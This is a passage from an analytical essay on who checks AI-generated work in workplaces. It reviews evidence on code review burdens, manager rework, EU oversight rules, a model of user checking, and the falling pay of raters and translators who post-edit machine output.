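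The evidence for even that increase is weak. In the paper's main model, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Core contributors' own changes may also have fallen simply because people selected for an unusually busy year tend to be less busy the next, just as the least active tend to become more active, with or without AI. Comparing programming languages should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot, which in 2021 suggested snippets of code and did not write whole pull requests.

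Coding agents can carry out a whole programming task. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that agents had written for open-source projects by August 2025. Core developers took slightly more part in the review discussions than less involved developers. They were also more likely to require the code to pass the project's automated tests before accepting it. Less involved developers more often accepted code without running any tests.

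Experienced developers seem to check more carefully, but they don't seem to check everything. Of the 6,819 agent-written pull requests that projects accepted, only 1,501 (22%) had any review comments. A reviewer can read code closely and have nothing to add, so the lack of comments on the other 78% doesn't mean they all went unread. But if experienced developers were examining most of this code in depth, we might expect more comments.

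### Twice the load for each reviewer

At one mid-sized software company, the amount of code to review grew much faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers there. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

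Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many pull requests this way as before, while still writing comments on about three a month. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, as automated reviewers took over some of the work.

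Because the total had tripled, these percentages hide an increase in human effort. A rough calculation is:

- **With a human reviewer's comment:** 3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7 times as many as before
- **Without one:** 3.1 × 79 ÷ 61 ≈ 4 times as many as before

People at the company were doing more real reviewing than before AI, but far more code was also getting through without it.

Senior staff also produced more code to review. He and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised the number of pull requests per developer by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 86% for managers. The differences between the engineering grades were not statistically significant, so AI did not simply shift writing to juniors and reviewing to seniors. The number of reviewers also grew by half, which suggests that the company spread reviewing across more people, although hiring may explain part of the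 growth.

The best recent evidence on who does the reviewing comes from Newman and colleagues, who surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. When asked how their ability to keep up with reviews had changed since the arrival of AI, 56% said it had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. The researchers also interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they commented on the most pull requests. The interviewees had a median of 14 years' professional experience, compared with 10 among the survey respondents.

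The interviewees complained that the same mistakes kept coming back and that authors didn't properly act on their comments, but in the survey, more developers said these problems had become rarer than said they had become more common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with a heavy review load may encounter careless authors more often. If so, the burden is concentrated on a minority of reviewers, who are somewhat more experienced than average.

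Faros AI's *AI-generated code is creating a code review burden for senior engineers* goes further and calls the extra work a "senior engineer tax". Faros AI sells software for tracking engineering teams, so it benefits if the problem sounds serious. The research evidence that review work has grown is much stronger than the evidence that most of the growth falls on senior engineers.

Some of the burden of checking may depend more on conscientiousness than on rank. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports complaints that some developers now approve any change in which an AI reviewer finds no serious problem. Those who still review as carefully as before feel overloaded. A careful junior developer could easily end up doing more checking than a senior colleague who approves everything.

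### Managers who redo AI-assisted work

Outside software, the most direct evidence comes from an April 2026 survey of 2,078 American workers, published in Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload*. In the survey, 57% of managers said they have had to fix or redo work from colleagues who relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of individual contributors and 63% of vice-presidents and top executives.

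We would expect this pattern if checking moves up the hierarchy, but managers also review more work of every kind. A manager who reads the reports of eight people will come across more bad AI-assisted reports than an employee who mostly sees their own, even if both are equally good at spotting them. The survey would need a comparison with work done without AI to show that AI has shifted checking upwards. The survey question also counts someone who fixed one email the same as someone who rewrites reports every week.

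Individual contributors could still do most of the fixing because there are more of them. In a company with 80 individual contributors and 20 managers, the survey's percentages imply that about 30 individual contributors and 11 managers have fixed or redone such work. Individual contributors would then make up nearly three-quarters of the people who have done so, although each manager may have done it more often.

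The sample probably isn't typical either. Founder Reports, a commercial publisher, recruited its respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Eighty-nine percent of them had used AI for work, about twice the share that Bick and colleagues found among US workers. The questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that the survey reached an unusually high share of AI users.

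The figures have been widely repeated. The Miami Herald's *Managers are fixing AI's mistakes more than anyone else, new survey finds* is the survey publisher's own article, which a content distributor sent to newspapers, and Trattner quotes the same 57%. Both repeat one survey, so they do not make its result any more certain.

### The editor who reads every summary

The Norwegian newspapers where an editor reads every AI summary come closest to this view's ideal. According to Trattner, the false report about Haaland happened because the AI misread a word. Anyone who compared the summary with the article could have caught this error, but an editor will also notice when a summary is literally accurate but misleading.

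The newspapers can check every summary because each check is quick. The summary is a few sentences long, and everything the editor needs is in the article below it. Suppose each reporter writes one article a day and the editor takes two minutes to check its summary. In an eight-hour day, one editor could check the summaries for 240 reporters, even if nobody flagged any errors. In the model's terms, inspecting an output takes 2 ÷ 480, or about 0.004, of the time a reporter spends producing the article.

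Few professional tasks are this easy to check. In Patwardhan and colleagues' test, experts took about 27% as long to assess a piece of work as to do it by hand. At that rate, one expert checking everything could keep up with fewer than four people working at their pre-AI speed, and fewer still if AI made them faster. An organisation that hopes to copy the newsroom should first find out how long a proper check takes.

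### The EU's requirement for competent overseers

European law will require a version of this arrangement for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

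Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority rules out a common arrangement in which, for example, a bank clerk watches a credit-scoring system that only the clerk's manager may overrule. But neither article requires the overseer to be senior or well paid. A newly trained employee with the power to reject the system's recommendations could qualify, so an employer could comply without assigning any checking to more senior staff.

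EU lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Employers will continue to choose who checks ordinary office drafts and code.

### Saving senior time for high-stakes work

The main objection to this view is that there are too few experts, and they have other work to do. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 28% of developers said that reviewing interfered with their other responsibilities at least half the time. One interviewee complained that managers see how quickly AI can write code but leave review time out of their estimates. Senior staff also train their juniors, and checking AI output leaves them less time for that.

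Defenders of the view can reply that experts need to check only the work where mistakes do the most damage. Suppose a company produces 1,000 outputs a month, and 5% of them are wrong. An error costs $10,000 in 100 of the outputs, such as client contracts, and $100 in the other 900. An expert has time to check 200 outputs and notices 80% of the errors in them.

| How the expert chooses 200 outputs | Expected damage prevented | Share of all expected damage |
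|---|---|---|
| At random | $8,720 | 16% |
| All 100 high-stakes outputs and 100 others | $40,400 | 74% |

The expert finds about eight errors either way, but choosing well prevents more than four times as much damage. These numbers are invented, and the advantage shrinks if the damage from an error varies less between outputs.

Some organisations already work like this. Gergely reports that Uber's code-review software estimates the risk of each change and prompts developers to pay extra attention to the risky ones. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 36% of developers said they assess a change's risk to decide how closely to review it.

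Someone has to judge the stakes before anyone has checked the work, which is difficult. A summary of an article about a footballer's photo shoot and a small repair to an email program would both have looked harmless. Judging risk by the type of document works well for contracts and drug doses, where everyone knows that mistakes are serious, but much less well when an unexpected error in a routine task causes the damage.

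Reviewers can also make authors do more of the work before they request an expert's review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests that AI had largely written. Most were willing to review such code if the change was limited in scope, the author explained the reasons for it and had tested it, and someone would take responsibility for it afterwards. If these conditions weren't met, they were more likely to put the review off, send it to someone else or reject the change.

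These conditions partly restore the system of referrals that AI disrupts. An author who has tested a change and can say which part they are unsure about shows the expert where to look. The developers in Newman and colleagues' survey seem to agree. When they chose the two most helpful of 14 ways to ease the burden of review, they most often chose expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it.

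## The view that each user checks their own AI output

The developers' favourite remedy for overloaded reviewers was for authors to review their own work first. On the view that each user checks their own AI output, that first review is usually the only one. Someone asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule, shorten an email or suggest a spreadsheet formula, then reads the answer and decides whether to trust it, without a colleague seeing the exchange.

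Users also have background knowledge that a later reviewer may lack. An accountant who wanted last year's sales by region will probably notice if the AI has used an earlier year's figures, but a manager who sees only the finished chart may not.

If users check their own AI output, occupations that use AI more also do more of the checking. In the United States, software developers, public relations specialists and chief executives would do a lot of it, and receptionists and bank tellers would do very little. Within an occupation, the heaviest users would do most of the checking. Suppose an office has 20 people who each ask AI for 30 things a week and 40 people who each ask for five. The first group receives 600 of the 800 outputs, so a third of the users do three-quarters of the checking.

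Age would matter a little too. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 26% of people aged 18 to 49 who use AI at work had used it daily in the previous week, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. Younger workers were also somewhat more likely to use it for writing (34% compared with 29%), but not for finding information or technical help.

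### AI usually helps with part of a task

Epoch AI's July 2026 survey shows most clearly how people combine AI with their own work. Ipsos (2026) ran it on a panel recruited from randomly sampled postal addresses, so its respondents are more representative than volunteers from an open online panel. Ipsos screened 1,747 adults to find 1,106 with jobs, then dropped three of those for poor-quality answers. The margin of error is about three percentage points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups.

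The survey covered ten tasks. For each task they used AI for, workers said how much of it the AI did, whether it now took less time, and how much they edited the output.

AI usually helped with only part of the task. Workers who design computer systems or software were the most likely to hand over all or nearly all of it, and only 10% did. For the other nine tasks, the figure was below 7%.

The view that users check their own AI output is more plausible when they use AI for only part of a task. A worker who gets three paragraphs of a report from a chatbot and writes the other ten will usually read the three while fitting them in, but one who has the chatbot write the whole report could send it on unread.

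Workers saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Checking the AI's output could explain some of the extra time, but Epoch AI also suggests that people may be doing more of the task or doing it better.

### What light editing can mean

Workers used 66% of AI outputs with at most minor edits, including 6% that they left unchanged. They revised 27% more extensively and largely reworked or redid 5%. These figures come from workers' own descriptions of how they handle each task, not from a comparison of drafts with finished documents.

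It is tempting to conclude that most AI output is good enough to use. But people only fix the faults they notice, so light editing could also mean that they aren't checking very carefully. The number of drafts they rework depends on both:

reworked drafts = drafts with a serious error × share of those errors that the user notices

The table shows two invented offices that would give the same answer in a survey.

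| | Drafts | With a serious error | Errors noticed | Drafts reworked | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, careful users | 100 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| Worse drafts, careless users | 100 | 20 | 25% | 5 | 15 |

Workers may edit AI output lightly because the drafts are good or because they check carelessly, and we can't tell which from the amount of editing or from their answers about time saved. Light editing should be quick in both cases, but Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time saved. Workers may have different ideas of what counts as a minor edit.

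Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. If even these models fall short, some of the lightly edited work from July probably had faults that users missed or accepted. However, most workers in the survey wanted help with only part of a task, and a model that can't do a researcher's job may still write a good paragraph.

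Whether a small edit reflects adequate checking also depends on the task. Someone who reads an AI-written email and changes two words may have checked everything that needed checking, but the same person making a two-word change to an AI-written data analysis may have corrected the wording and left a wrong formula in place.

### How long users spend checking

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time employees who do most of their work on a computer, half in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom and Australia. The survey ran between December 2025 and January 2026 and asked how workers divide the time they spend on AI. Respondents reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the researchers call "botsitting".

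| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Debugging, such as finding out what went wrong and trying again | 1.7 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching between tools | 0.2 |

People spent only 2.2 of the 6.4 hours reviewing output. Debugging includes correcting errors, so counting it as supervision too would bring the total to as much as 3.9 hours. People spent about another 6.2 hours a week using AI to produce work, or about 21 minutes of reviewing for each hour of producing. These figures are rough because few people track their time so precisely.

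The breakdown fits the view that users check their own AI output. Respondents spent 2.2 hours reviewing AI output, but only 0.2 hours on a category that includes cleaning up AI work passed on by colleagues. Clean-up is still common, as 77% had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the previous month, and 30% did so at least weekly.

The burden also rises with use. Among workers who used AI for less than a fifth of their working time, 35% said they often had to do this kind of upkeep, compared with 74% of those who used it for at least half. Heavy users were also about twice as likely to clean up AI-assisted work every week (39% versus 20%), and each cleanup took them slightly longer.

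### Who admits to cutting corners

The same survey suggests that many users don't check properly. Hinds and colleagues report that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", meaning that they pass on AI work they haven't verified, don't fully understand or couldn't defend. This figure is easy to misread, because a worker counts towards it by admitting to any one of several practices:

- **Understanding:** 41% sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked.
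- **Judgement:** 38% use tools their employer hasn't approved, 37% use approved tools in ways that break the rules, and 12% knowingly pass on output they believe is wrong.
- **Responsibility:** 28% have blamed AI for a mistake of their own.

Some of these have little to do with checking. The 69% would include a worker who uses an unapproved chatbot but verifies every sentence it produces. A better measure is the share who sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked, which averages 39%, though this still includes people who did so only once, with a trivial message.

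Heavy users do more upkeep, but they also admit to more of these practices. Among those who used AI for at least half their working time, 82% admitted to at least one, compared with 50% of the lightest users. Someone who handles ten times as many outputs has more chances both to check and to skip checking, so upkeep and admissions could both rise even if the share of outputs they check stays the same.

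The researchers found smaller differences by age, rank and sex after adjusting for industry, role and how heavily people use AI. Generation Z workers, born from the late 1990s onwards, were 19% more likely than older workers to admit to one of the practices. Managers were 6% more likely than either executives or employees who don't manage anyone, and men were 8% more likely than women.

These are relative differences, and the report doesn't make clear whether they refer to probabilities or odds. If 65% of older workers admitted to one of the practices, a 19% higher probability would mean 77% of young workers did, while 19% higher odds would mean 69%.

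Hinds and colleagues suggest that young workers haven't done the work by hand for long enough to know what is missing, and that managers are short of time because they face demands from their bosses and their staff. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey tests neither. Young workers might also be more willing to admit to breaking the rules.

The Work AI Institute, which published the survey, describes itself as the research centre of Glean, a company that sells workplace AI software (quoted in beSpacific's *The Work AI Index 2026*). The report argues that workers would have less upkeep to do if their AI tools had better access to company information, which is what such software offers. Several of the authors are university researchers, and they acknowledge that the sample is biased towards senior staff and technology firms. About a third of respondents worked in IT, and 87% used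 AI at work, roughly twice the share among American workers in general.

### A model of when users check

Huang and colleagues' model shows why two people with the same AI tool may check its work very differently. A worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to AI. A worker who delegates decides how much effort to put into checking, and redoes the task by hand if they notice an error. The example below uses the paper's default values for a worker whose cost of doing the task by hand is 3.

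| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p*<sub>w</sub> | Chance that the worker gets the task right by hand | 0.75 |
| *p*<sub>a</sub> | Chance that the AI gets it right | 0.65 |
| *C* | Worker's cost of doing the task by hand | 3 |
| *b* | Worker's benefit if the final result is right | 8 |
| *l* | Worker's loss if it is wrong | 6 |
| *d* | Share of tasks the worker delegates | 0 to 1 |
| *s* | Effort the worker puts into checking, which also costs *s* | 0 to 1 |
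| *α* | Worker's skill at checking | Varies |
| *φ* | Chance that the worker notices an AI error | 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2*αs*) |

Costs and benefits have arbitrary units, and running the AI costs nothing. The chance that the final result is right is

success = (1 − *d*) × *p*<sub>w</sub> + *d* × (*p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) × *φ* × *p*<sub>w</sub>)

The last part covers cases where the AI is wrong and the worker notices, then does the task correctly by hand. Each delegated task changes the worker's payoff by the same amount, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing.

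If the worker does the task by hand, it succeeds 75% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 3 = 1.5. If the worker delegates it without checking, it succeeds only 65% of the time, but the worker avoids the 3 subtracted for doing the task, and the average payoff is 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. The worker therefore delegates, even though the task succeeds less often.

The remaining decision is whether to check. Redoing a wrong output costs 3 and has a 75% chance of turning a loss of 6 into a benefit of 8, an improvement of 14. Noticing an error is therefore worth 0.75 × 14 − 3 = 7.5 to the worker. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so

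gain from checking = 0.35 × 7.5 × *φ* − *s* = 2.625 × *φ* − *s*

The first bit of effort raises the chance of noticing an error by 2*α* for each unit of *s*. It pays off only if 2.625 × 2*α* is more than 1, which means that *α* has to be above about 0.19. A worker with less skill than this would spend more on checking than it brings in, and so doesn't check at all. Above the threshold, the best amount of effort is

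*s* = √(2.625 ÷ 2*α*) − 1 ÷ 2*α*

The table shows the results for workers who differ only in how well they check. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the worker's costs.

| Worker | Effort *s* | AI errors noticed | Success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | n/a | n/a | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| *α* below 0.19 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
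| *α* = 0.3 | 0.42 | 20% | 70% | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| *α* = 0.5 | 0.62 | 38% | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| *α* = 1 | 0.65 | 56% | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| *α* = 2 | 0.56 | 69% | 83% | 4.4 | 9.2 |

The paper considers values of *α* only up to 1, so the last row goes beyond its range to show an exceptionally good checker. Out of 100 tasks, the AI gets 65 right. This checker notices about 24 of the 35 errors, redoes those tasks and gets 18 right, for a total of 83. The weakest checkers notice none and stay at 65.

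The best checker also puts in slightly less effort than the worker with a skill of 1. Hours spent checking, which surveys such as the *Work AI Index* measure, are therefore an unreliable guide to how many errors people catch.

### How equal access can widen gaps in quality

Without AI, all the workers in the table do equally good work. Once they all have the same AI tool, their success rates range from 65% to 80%, or up to 83% if the exceptional checker is included. This happens even if no worker is lazy, overconfident or irrational. Every worker is better off with the tool, including the weakest checkers, whose payoff doubles while their employer's falls by about a quarter.

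An employer might not foresee which employees will be good at checking AI output. Before AI, the quality of a person's work showed how well they did the task, but not how well they could spot mistakes in someone else's work. Two analysts with identical records could become the best and worst performers on the team after it starts using AI.

Hinds and colleagues found a similar pattern in the *Work AI Index*. People who said AI had improved both the speed and the quality of their work spent a larger share of their AI time on upkeep than those who reported less benefit (40% against 33%), and more of them had caught and fixed an AI error in the past month (79% against 64%). We would expect this if good checkers gain most from AI. But people judged the quality of their own work, and careless workers who miss errors may sincerely believe their work has improved.

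In the model, a more accurate AI can lower a worker's success rate. For example, suppose a faster worker can do the task by hand at a cost of 1 but is poor at checking, with an *α* of 0.1. When the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker's payoff is 3.5 from doing the task by hand and 3.1 from unchecked delegation, so the worker does it by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If a new version is right 70% of the time, the payoff from unchecked delegation rises to 3.8. The worker switches to the AI, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

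The same worker would also switch after merely hearing that the AI was right 70% of the time. If the AI were still right only 65% of the time, the success rate would fall to 65%. Huang and colleagues find that a tight time limit can have a similar effect, because some people who would rather do the task by hand no longer have time.

### Giving users a reason to check

In the model, workers check more when errors harm them more. If a wrong result did the worker no harm, noticing an error would be worth 0.75 × 8 − 3 = 3 instead of 7.5, and the skill needed to make checking worthwhile would rise from 0.19 to 0.48. More workers would then pass on AI output without checking it.

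The differences between industries in the *Work AI Index* fit this idea. In professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, 28% of workers sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked, compared with 32% in healthcare and 42% in construction. Lawyers and doctors may check more because their mistakes can end a career, though they also have more training in the subjects they use AI for.

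Employers can also track quality alongside productivity. Where they tracked only productivity, 74% of workers admitted to at least one of the survey's careless practices, compared with 64% where they tracked both. Organisations that measure quality probably differ in many other ways, so the measurement may not account for the whole difference.

Another option is to pay people for checking. Huang and colleagues add a reward for each unit of effort, equal to a fifth of what the effort costs. For the worker in the main example, this lowers the skill needed to make checking worthwhile from 0.19 to about 0.15. The reward works only if the employer can observe the effort, because a worker who gets credit for ticking a box marked "reviewed" has little reason to do the review.

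### What the model leaves out

Huang and colleagues chose their default values to make these effects visible, not to describe a real workplace. The value of 6 for a failure, for example, doesn't come from any measurement. The success rates of 65% and 83% come from an example and aren't estimates of how often real workers get things right.

The losses also depend on the AI being less accurate than the worker. If the AI in the main example were right 80% of the time, even someone who never checked would do better than the 75% they managed by hand. A worker with a skill of 1 would reach about 86%, so there would still be a gap, but nobody's work would get worse. The skill needed to make checking worthwhile would rise to 0.33, so fewer people would check. As AI improves, this case may become more realistic than the main example for many tasks.

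In the model, skill at checking is also separate from skill at doing the task. In practice, people who are better at the task are probably also better at checking, which could reverse the conclusion about gaps. A novice who succeeds 55% of the time without AI gains ten points by accepting every output of an AI that is right 65% of the time. An expert who goes from 75% to 80% gains five, so the gap between them narrows from 20 points to 15.

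Nobody has tested the model properly against real behaviour. The paper fits it to one clinician from a study of chest X-rays, using 38 cases, but presents this as an illustration, not as evidence for the theory. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's help did so in 15. The estimate of the clinician's checking skill therefore rests on the one additional case that the clinician and AI together got right compared with the AI alone.

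In the model, a check can only improve the output, so to make the data fit, the researchers also had to exclude cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI. A real user may change a correct figure to a wrong one.

Finally, the model has one worker, one task and no colleagues. It can explain why a user doesn't check, but it can't predict whether a manager or client would catch the error. It also keeps skills fixed, so the worker can't get better at checking with practice or worse at the task from lack of practice.

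### Users who work outside their own field

People often use AI for things they can't do themselves, and relying on them to check its output is riskiest in those cases. In the *Work AI Index*, 63% of workers said AI lets them do things they couldn't do before, and 48% turn to it before trying to solve a problem themselves. OpenAI also found that over 40% of occupation-specific ChatGPT messages concern another occupation's tasks, which suggests that such use is common.

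A marketer might ask a chatbot for a database query that counts last month's customers. The query runs and returns a plausible number, but it double-counts anyone who placed two orders. The marketer knows what they wanted and has good reason to get it right, but can't read the query.

Some checks don't require that expertise. The marketer could run the query on ten customers and count them by hand, or compare the result with a figure the finance team has published. The first check would catch the double counting if the sample included someone with two orders, and the second would catch it if finance had counted the same thing. Otherwise, the marketer would have to ask an analyst to read the query, and if everyone in marketing did that, the analysts would soon have as much to review as the senior developers.

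## The view that checking falls to lower-paid workers

People who hold this view think that when analysts and senior developers are too busy to check AI output, many employers will hire someone cheaper to do it. They reason that AI lets employers separate a professional's checking from the rest of the job. A translator who works from scratch words each sentence and checks it along the way, and the client pays one price for both. Once a machine writes the draft, the client can pay for checking alone. Correcting a page looks easier than writing one, so the client offers less for it, even if finding a subtle mistake takes as much knowledge as before.

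The saving can be large. Suppose a company pays ten writers $60,000 a year each and replaces them with AI that costs $50,000 and two checkers who earn $40,000 each. Its costs fall from $600,000 to $130,000. If the checkers worked at the speed of the experts in OpenAI's test, they could properly assess only about seven writers' worth of output. The company could hire a third checker and still save $430,000. But a manager who never sees the missed errors may prefer to have the two checkers work faster.

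### The reverse centaur

The best-known version of this argument comes from the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow. His *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025) takes two terms from the study of automation. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who has to assist one, at a pace someone else sets.

Doctorow's main example is a summer reading guide that the media company Hearst published in 2025, which recommended books that don't exist. One freelance writer had his name on nearly everything in the 64-page supplement. The journalist Jason Koebler had compiled similar lists as an intern, but in a team of three led by an experienced journalist, with a fact-checking department to support them. Doctorow argues that one person could not have done the work without AI. In his view, the freelancer's real job was to approve text he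 had no time to check and to take the blame when it was wrong.

Doctorow checks AI output too. He once used a transcription program to search 30 hours of podcasts for a quotation, then listened to the recording to confirm it. He calls himself a centaur here because he chose the tool and decided how to use it. The distinction depends on who controls the work, so a well-paid employee with an impossible quota could also be a reverse centaur. In the reading guide example, Doctorow acknowledges that we don't know whether the writer's boss told him to use AI, and doesn't report what the writer earned.

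Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a blog, quotes a speech by Doctorow on the financial motive for replacing a worker with AI, which is that the employer keeps half the worker's salary and gives the other half to the AI company. Taken literally, this split leaves no money for a checker, so hiring someone to catch the AI's mistakes would reduce the profit of the employer or the AI company.

In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler sees the reverse centaur as temporary. Delivery drivers would first look after a mostly automated vehicle, and later a robot would drive it with nobody on board. If he is right, low-paid checking will disappear as the machines improve, though the workers may not find better jobs.

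### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people can blame the operator nearest to an automated system for a failure the operator had little power to control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but points out that the designers had not given them the information they needed and that managers had ignored weeks of trouble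 with a clogged pipe.

A checker who gets five minutes per document and no access to its sources is in a similar position. But the moral crumple zone doesn't depend on low pay. Elish's other main example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and airline pilots earn good salaries. Her argument explains why an organisation might want a person beside the machine, but not why that person would be poorly paid. Public blame also doesn't settle who is legally liable.

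### People who rate AI answers

AI companies rely on many contract workers to write examples for their models, compare answers and look for mistakes. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes the conditions of such workers in the United States.

The researchers surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to see it and to answer, and the union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad. The percentages are therefore better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are.

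Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About two-thirds said they also spend at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they are paid for that time. For someone with the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week lower the effective wage to about $13.60 an hour, and eight hours lower it to about $11.80.

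Time limits make careful checking harder. Sixty-nine percent of respondents have to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said it is often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described getting five minutes' pay to review a video that could last three hours. Training is another weakness. Only 15% called theirs highly effective, and 46% said they get tasks they aren't trained for at least several times a week.

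The study also reports that Google changed its instructions to raters in late 2024. The company had encouraged them to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but began encouraging them to rate whatever parts they understood. One rater recalled being told to ask Gemini, Google's model, instead of researching an unfamiliar subject. A rater who does this could easily approve an error because the same model repeats it.

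Raters do catch serious mistakes. One recognised that a model was wrong to recommend ginkgo, a herbal supplement, to control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. But raters usually judge answers to train or test a model. Although this may lower the model's error rate for everyone, raters don't see the answer a nurse or an accountant later receives, so somebody else still has to check it.

A few people in the study do check finished work. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects for the contractor Accenture, said her team has to fix all of an AI tool's errors before the text reaches the client. She feels as if the writers spend a quarter of their day dealing with complaints about quality, because the client wants proof that its own tool, not the writers, made the mistakes.

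### Translators who correct machine drafts

Translation is the clearest test of this view because the translators who now correct machine drafts used to do the whole job. This correction is called post-editing. In the Chinese newspaper article *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, says companies in China complete about 40% of translation tasks by post-editing and nearly 30% by technology alone.

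In a survey of freelancers by GTS Translation, a translation company, 48% said they do post-editing frequently and another 40% occasionally, while 86% said that AI and post-editing have influenced what clients expect to pay. tcworld's *The state of machine translation post editing* reports 212 replies from 3,300 translators and a margin of error of about 6.7%. That margin allows only for chance. Translators who do a lot of post-editing may have been more likely to answer, and 94% of those contacted didn't reply.

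Evidence on rates comes mostly from individual translators and news reports:

- **Subtitles:** FT中文网's *How AI has de-skilled translation*, from the Financial Times's Chinese site, quotes Petr Čermoch, who translates English television into Czech. One big agency paid $5 per minute of video for translation and cut this to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing.
- **General translation:** Hult (2026), in *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results*, passes on prices from the blog Boing Boing. These are typically $0.15 to $0.30 a word for human translation and $0.05 to $0.15 for post-editing.
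- **Chinese translation:** 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), based on interviews with four translators, reports a fall from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200.

A translator's hourly earnings are the rate multiplied by the amount of work done in an hour. If the rate halves, the translator has to work twice as fast to earn the same. The table applies this to the three reports, comparing the bottom of each old range with the bottom of the new one, and likewise for the top.

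| Source | New rate as a share of the old | Speed needed to earn the same |
|---|---|---|
| FT中文网 | 30% | 3.3 times as fast |
| Hult | 33–50% | 2–3 times as fast |
| 虎嗅网 | 40–43% | 2.3–2.5 times as fast |

The figures are imperfect. Hult also gives the post-editing rate as 50–70% of the former human rate, which doesn't match the prices in the same message. The Chinese comparison is between the price of high-end translation in 2017 and a common price today, after a pandemic and a retreat by foreign companies had also reduced demand. Still, all three reports show much lower pay for the same amount of text, either for post-editing or in today's AI-assisted market.

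Whether translators earn less per hour depends on how much faster they can work. Experts in OpenAI's test needed 27% as long to assess a piece of work as to do it themselves. At that pace, Čermoch would need 27 hours just to assess a job that used to take him 100. He would have to finish it in 30 hours to earn his old hourly wage, leaving three hours for corrections. Subtitles may be quicker to check than the reports and spreadsheets in that test, but a rate this low gives translators a strong reason to let awkward sentences through.

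### Freelancers who clean up AI output

Clients who use AI themselves often hire someone to repair the result. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* traces the often-quoted rise in such listings to internal data that the marketplace Freelancer.com gave the Guardian. The data includes 10,760 listings from August 2025 to June 2026 with phrases such as "correct AI" and "AI hallucination". Graphic design was the most common category, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing.

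Upwork reported a 70% annual rise in jobs fixing AI output, and Fiverr reported that searches for "AI cleanup" grew more than twentyfold between 2023 and 2026. These figures don't measure how many people found work or what they earned. Some of the increase could come from clients who always needed an editor and now mention that the draft came from AI.

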